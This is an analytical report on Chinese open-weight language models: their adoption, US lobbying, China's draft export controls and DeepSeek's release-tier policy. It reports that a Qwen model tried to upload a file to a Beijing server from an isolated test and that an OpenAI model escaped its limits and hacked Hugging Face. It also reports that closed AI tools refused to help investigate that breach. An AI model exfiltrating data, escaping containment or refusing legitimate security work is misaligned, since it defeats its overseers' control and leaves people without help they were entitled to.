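Chinese open models have many users, but the largest published numbers are the hardest to interpret. The industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to People's Daily. Downloads can outnumber users because one developer may download the same model many times, and automated systems often do so whenever they start up. The total is also far above earlier independent counts. In the data that Meinhardt and colleagues present from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, neither Qwen nor DeepSeek had reached 400 million cumulative downloads by October 2025. Growth since then, other companies' models and other download sites could explain part of the gap, but nobody can compare the ministry's figure with these counts until the ministry publishes its method.

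The other prominent number comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one API. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there, and they had led the ranking for 29 weeks. Unlike a download count, this figure measures actual use. But it covers "Chinese AI models", which may include closed ones, and it excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba and anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

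OpenRouter is also small compared with the whole market. People's Daily reports that China uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day, so the Chinese models' use on OpenRouter that week equaled only about 3% of a week's use in China. Token counts overstate the number of people involved, because a coding agent may reread the same files at every step of a long task.

Data from Hugging Face are better evidence, though the available counts end in 2025. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on the site and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of new models adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model. Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so this is a stronger sign that developers were working with Chinese models, even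 if many of the adapted models were experiments.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found a similar lead. It counted more adaptations of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. This is the most convincing of the adoption figures because the centre had no reason to exaggerate China's success. The figure does not measure how many businesses rely on the models or what they earn from them.

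### Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 in Singapore

In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a language model for Southeast Asia built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Qwen3 already supported 119 languages and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, so AI Singapore could concentrate on the region's languages. It also avoided the cost of the original training, which few countries of Singapore's size could justify. Leslie Teo, who directs AI Singapore's AI products, called the collaboration a milestone in making AI more inclusive and more representative of Southeast Asia.

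Alibaba immediately gained a government customer whose choice other buyers in the region would notice. Meinhardt and colleagues think the decision may also bring commercial traffic from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud. This benefit is less certain because users can run the open weights with another provider.

The Chinese government gained an example for its diplomacy. People's Daily presents the model as proof that Chinese open source is making AI more inclusive, which is the Action Plan's main appeal to developing countries. Yet the newspaper credits Alibaba and AI Singapore and mentions no Chinese ministry, although a party newspaper would have good reason to mention one. The state seems to have benefited from a deal that the two organizations made for their own purposes.

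Singapore can keep using its copy whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides later. But if AI Singapore wants a better base model and Alibaba opens only the smaller models of a new generation, it will have to accept one of those, pay for access to the flagship or move its work to another company's model.

### Foreign objections and the American lobbying campaign

Many foreign critics worry about this kind of dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that an open model does not free its users if they reach it through a foreign company's cloud service. Huawei, for example, sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A customer there may depend on Chinese suppliers for the model, the servers and the network. Hosting the weights oneself, the usual answer to this concern, works for an American software company but much less well for a poor country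 without large data centres, and such countries are the main audience for China's offer.

Another complaint is political bias. Chinese models carry some political discipline in the weights themselves, as Webster puts it, so it remains when someone runs the model abroad. Users can test for it and retrain the model to reduce it, which they could not do with a closed model. But nobody can identify a model's bias by reading its weights, and without the training data, users find only the bias they test for. Undetected bias may hardly matter to a company that wants to fix software, but it matters a great deal to a school or a news service.

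Security worries became more concrete in October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, as Stan reports. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is true, having the weights is not enough to make a model safe, especially when the model can act on a computer by itself. A user who hosts the model can at least block its internet access.

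These concerns led to a political fight in the United States in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials about distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton demanded that the government ban its contractors from using Chinese open models. Lawmakers also questioned the food delivery company DoorDash about using one.

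Many American companies lobbied against restrictions. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House not to limit access to Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against premature limits on open weights in general. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed within days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026) in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？*. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a general ban, but that safeguards are hard to preserve once a very powerful model is open. He wanted safety tests for all powerful models and action against large-scale distillation.

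The companies had money at stake. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites data from the marketplace OpenRouter showing that Chinese open models made up more than 30% of US companies' weekly usage there between February and July 2026. An OpenRouter analyst estimated that these models cost 60% to 80% less than leading American ones. The article also quotes a startup founder who predicted that a ban would instantly bankrupt hundreds of American companies. That is hard to believe, since most could switch to a more expensive model. Nvidia sells the chips on which customers run open models.

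Hugging Face had a better argument from experience. After an OpenAI model escaped its limits and broke into the site's systems, some closed AI tools rejected requests to help with the investigation because their safety rules classified it as hacking. The staff needed a capable model that no outside company could switch off or restrict, so they ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the breach.

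The campaign did not prevent every restriction. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, consider it unclear how the order applies to models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models.

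## What limits does the state place on releasing model weights?

China's oldest binding limits on language models concern what chatbots tell the public. A rule that the internet regulator finalized in July 2023 applies to companies that offer generative AI services to people in mainland China. They must uphold "core socialist values" and keep illegal content, including calls to subvert the state, out of their output. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator.

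These duties apply to anyone who runs a public chatbot in China, including a company that builds one on downloaded weights, but not to someone who runs the weights privately or abroad. The content rules therefore influence how developers train their models but do little to stop a company from publishing the weights.

### What might trigger a clampdown

Webster thinks dissidents are unlikely to prompt the government to close open models, though observers have long speculated that it would do so once the models helped dissidents evade censorship and organize against the Communist Party. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI had helped write it. Running the most capable models also takes hardware that few dissidents could afford. Discontent strong enough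 to overwhelm the state's targeted repression would threaten the Party with or without AI.

The hardware point is the weakest of these, since a small model on a laptop can already write a leaflet. But Webster's argument doesn't depend on it, because a dissident's main difficulty is distributing the leaflet.

Webster thinks cyberattacks could more plausibly change officials' minds. As models get better at writing code and acting on their own, an attacker could turn a Chinese open model against Chinese targets. Webster cites a preliminary July assessment of Kimi K3, in which the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated top Chinese models as lagging significantly in offensive cyber abilities. If Chinese officials were counting on that lag, they may become less tolerant of open releases as the models improve.

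According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers controls on technology exports, had been leading closed-door talks on possible restrictions since June. The national planning agency took part, as did companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

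### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to China's export catalogue in Announcement No. 48. The catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The proposals are not binding before a final catalogue takes effect.

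The same announcement included a duty that has applied since the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports that companies must register on MOFCOM's online platform before exporting any technology on the draft list, and that this also applies to exports that had begun but not finished. In its published answers to journalists, MOFCOM cited Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as its authority to impose the duty.

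The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the others in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries want to prohibit 14 and restrict 26. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, sets out the criteria for models and agents. The table combines these criteria with two cyber entries that MOFCOM named.

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
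| Large models trained on China's "important data" | Restricted |
| Large models that meet any one of three tests: training compute of at least 10^26 FLOPs, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability | Restricted |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Other agents above set performance levels | Restricted |
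| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

The first two tests for large models measure size, one by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train the model, and the other by parameters, another name for weights. Rong puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it in the global top ten, so it would meet the third test.

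A developer can calculate a model's size in advance, but its rank depends on which comparison the ministry uses and on what rivals release. A model restricted in March could be free to export by June if several better ones had appeared. MOFCOM promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but it is unlikely to revise a legal list as often as AI rankings change.

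The data rules apply to models of any size. China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a broader and less sensitive category. Under the draft, a company could not export a model trained on core data, and it would need a licence to export one trained on important data. Developers that train mainly on public web pages may never encounter either rule, but a hospital group or power company that trains a model on its own records is more likely to.

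Agents are subject to a long list of technical criteria. Under the planning threshold, an agent is restricted if it can split a task into at least 20 linked steps with 80% accuracy and complete the steps with a 90% success rate. Other thresholds cover systems in which 60 or more agents work at once and agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. These numbers are less precise than they look because the same agent can score very differently on easy and hard tasks.

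The cyber entries fit Webster's prediction fairly well. MOFCOM said it banned malicious-code technology because attackers could use it against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and because non-state groups could obtain it. It also said that AI must remain under human control, in line with Xi's speech in July. It did not cite dissent as a reason, although a commerce ministry would be unlikely to do so.

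### The exceptions

The draft controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. Rong concludes that the published versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max will therefore face no real restriction, and that the exception does not apply to ERNIE 5.0, a closed model.

MOFCOM offers an automatic licence, a simplified permit meant to let a company export almost as soon as it applies. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies can use it to open-source models in future. The licence is also available for joint research with foreign resources, work on international standards, and data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad.

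Even for an automatic licence, a company has to apply before it publishes. MOFCOM presented this licence as a convenience for restricted technologies, so a company presumably could not use it to publish a prohibited one, such as a model trained on core data.

Selling access to a model does not count as exporting it. MOFCOM looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and it does not when customers use the model through an API, an app or a web page. MOFCOM also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though some weights then leave the country.

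### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, on 40 trillion tokens of ordinary public text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, with two used to run the model forward and four to calculate how to correct its weights.

6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs

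This is about an eighth of the threshold in the first test, and the model has half the number of parameters set in the second. The company could export it freely based on size alone, but the model is still restricted if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Efficient design makes such a case quite likely. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, according to its full name. By the same formula, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOPs, nearly five times as many as it used for Qwen3. The formula leaves out later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal of compute. Even so, the ranking and parameter tests will probably cover many Chinese models that the compute test would miss.

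What the company does with its restricted model then matters a great deal:

- **Open release.** The company registers now, or applies for an automatic licence once the catalogue is in force. After publication the model is public technology, and the controls no longer cover it.
- **Private transfer.** The company wants to install unpublished weights in a foreign bank's data centre. It must register now, and under the draft it would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. If it put the weights on its own cloud servers abroad instead, it could use an automatic licence.
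- **API sale.** The bank sends its requests to the company's servers in China. The company needs no technology export licence, because the weights do not move.

The ministry would thus examine a transfer to one known bank more closely than a release to everyone in the world. The bank is easier to hold to account than an anonymous downloader, so this difference makes little sense as a precaution against misuse. It makes more sense if the ministry mainly wants to stop foreign companies from gaining exclusive control of Chinese technology.

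Rong's account of the draft's origins supports that explanation. Manus, a startup that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. Rong thinks the affair gave the new controls an important push.

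The registration duty would have given officials earlier notice. It covers transfers of ownership to a foreign party, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and other cases that MOFCOM specifies. The list does not name open release, but a worldwide open licence permits use abroad.

### A lever or a preference for openness?

The first reported registrations came within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The post is good evidence that the state wanted to signal business as usual, but weaker evidence of what the companies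 had to do.

Its wording also leaves unclear whether registration is only a notification or a grant of permission. MOFCOM described registration as a way to learn about demand for technology exports and guard against risks. A simple notification would not need to give companies any rights. If registering companies do receive permission, officials may also be able to withhold it, and the temporary duty would already work much like a licence.

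*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. The draft partly supports her view. Webster had already concluded that the government could stop a release, but it would have had to intervene case by case. Under the draft, developers of the strongest models would have to apply to the ministry before every release. To block these releases, officials would only need to move open-sourcing from the automatic licence to the ordinary one.

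MOFCOM has also promised to make exports easier for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives other governments a reason to join. This would matter little for open models as long as anyone can download them, but it would matter a great deal if China withheld its best ones.

On the other reading, the government is steering companies towards open release. MOFCOM gave encouraging open source as one of its reasons for the AI controls, and the draft makes open release easier than most private transfers. A company facing a slow review of a transfer to a foreign customer could publish the weights and let the customer download them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say the changes will not impede technological exchange, though a state newspaper would be expected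 to carry that view.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of the controls' effect. On 21 November, five weeks after the duty began, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that the company had recently published the model's full weights, and called it the largest open model in the world. The new procedure therefore did not prevent the release of a model well above the 2-trillion-parameter limit, and the Party's main newspaper celebrated it. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed that month is weak evidence about the controls, because the company had commercial reasons to do so.

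The two readings are compatible. Officials for now prefer open release to a quiet sale abroad, but they are building a procedure that would let them change their minds. After the summer talks, Gradient Flow concluded that Chinese open models were not about to disappear but that users should stop taking future releases for granted, and the October draft makes that advice more reasonable.

### DeepSeek's own limits

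Seven weeks after the announcement, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy setting its own limits. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by their ability in each area.

Tier L1 covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight models already available. DeepSeek may publish an L1 model's weights once the model passes a safety assessment. L2 models match or exceed the best open models but are weaker than the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled channels. Before release, they need further analysis, measures to reduce the risks and approval from a new ethics committee.

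L3 models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek may open one only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines, the committee approves, and the company keeps traceable written records. If DeepSeek judges the risk unacceptable, it will not release the model.

For open weights, the assessment has to cover the model as users download it, without the filters on DeepSeek's own servers. It also has to account for users being able to train away the model's refusals.

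The tiers are relative to other models and have no fixed numerical limits. This makes some sense, because publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download. But if a rival opens a stronger model, DeepSeek's next one could be rated L1 instead of L2 without being any safer. Each open release also raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small steps could take open models well past a level that DeepSeek would have refused to reach in a single release. The red lines are supposed to prevent this, and DeepSeek decides where they lie and how much margin is enough.

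DeepSeek's tiers and the state's tests would also flag different models. A small model that is unusually capable in biology could be L3 but meet none of the ministry's three tests for large models. A model in the global top ten would need a licence even if it were L1 in all four risk areas.

Yicai Global describes the policy as internal to DeepSeek and mentions no ministry that ordered or approved it. DeepSeek draws the committee's members from its management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, arguing that they support research, transparency and society's defences.

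The committee's form suggests some influence from regulation. Measures that the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued in 2023 require organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and has a chair and two vice-chairs. These rules could explain why the company chose this kind of body, but not why it gave the body power over open releases. The timing is equally consistent with pressure from the October announcement and with the company expecting its next models to be much more dangerous.
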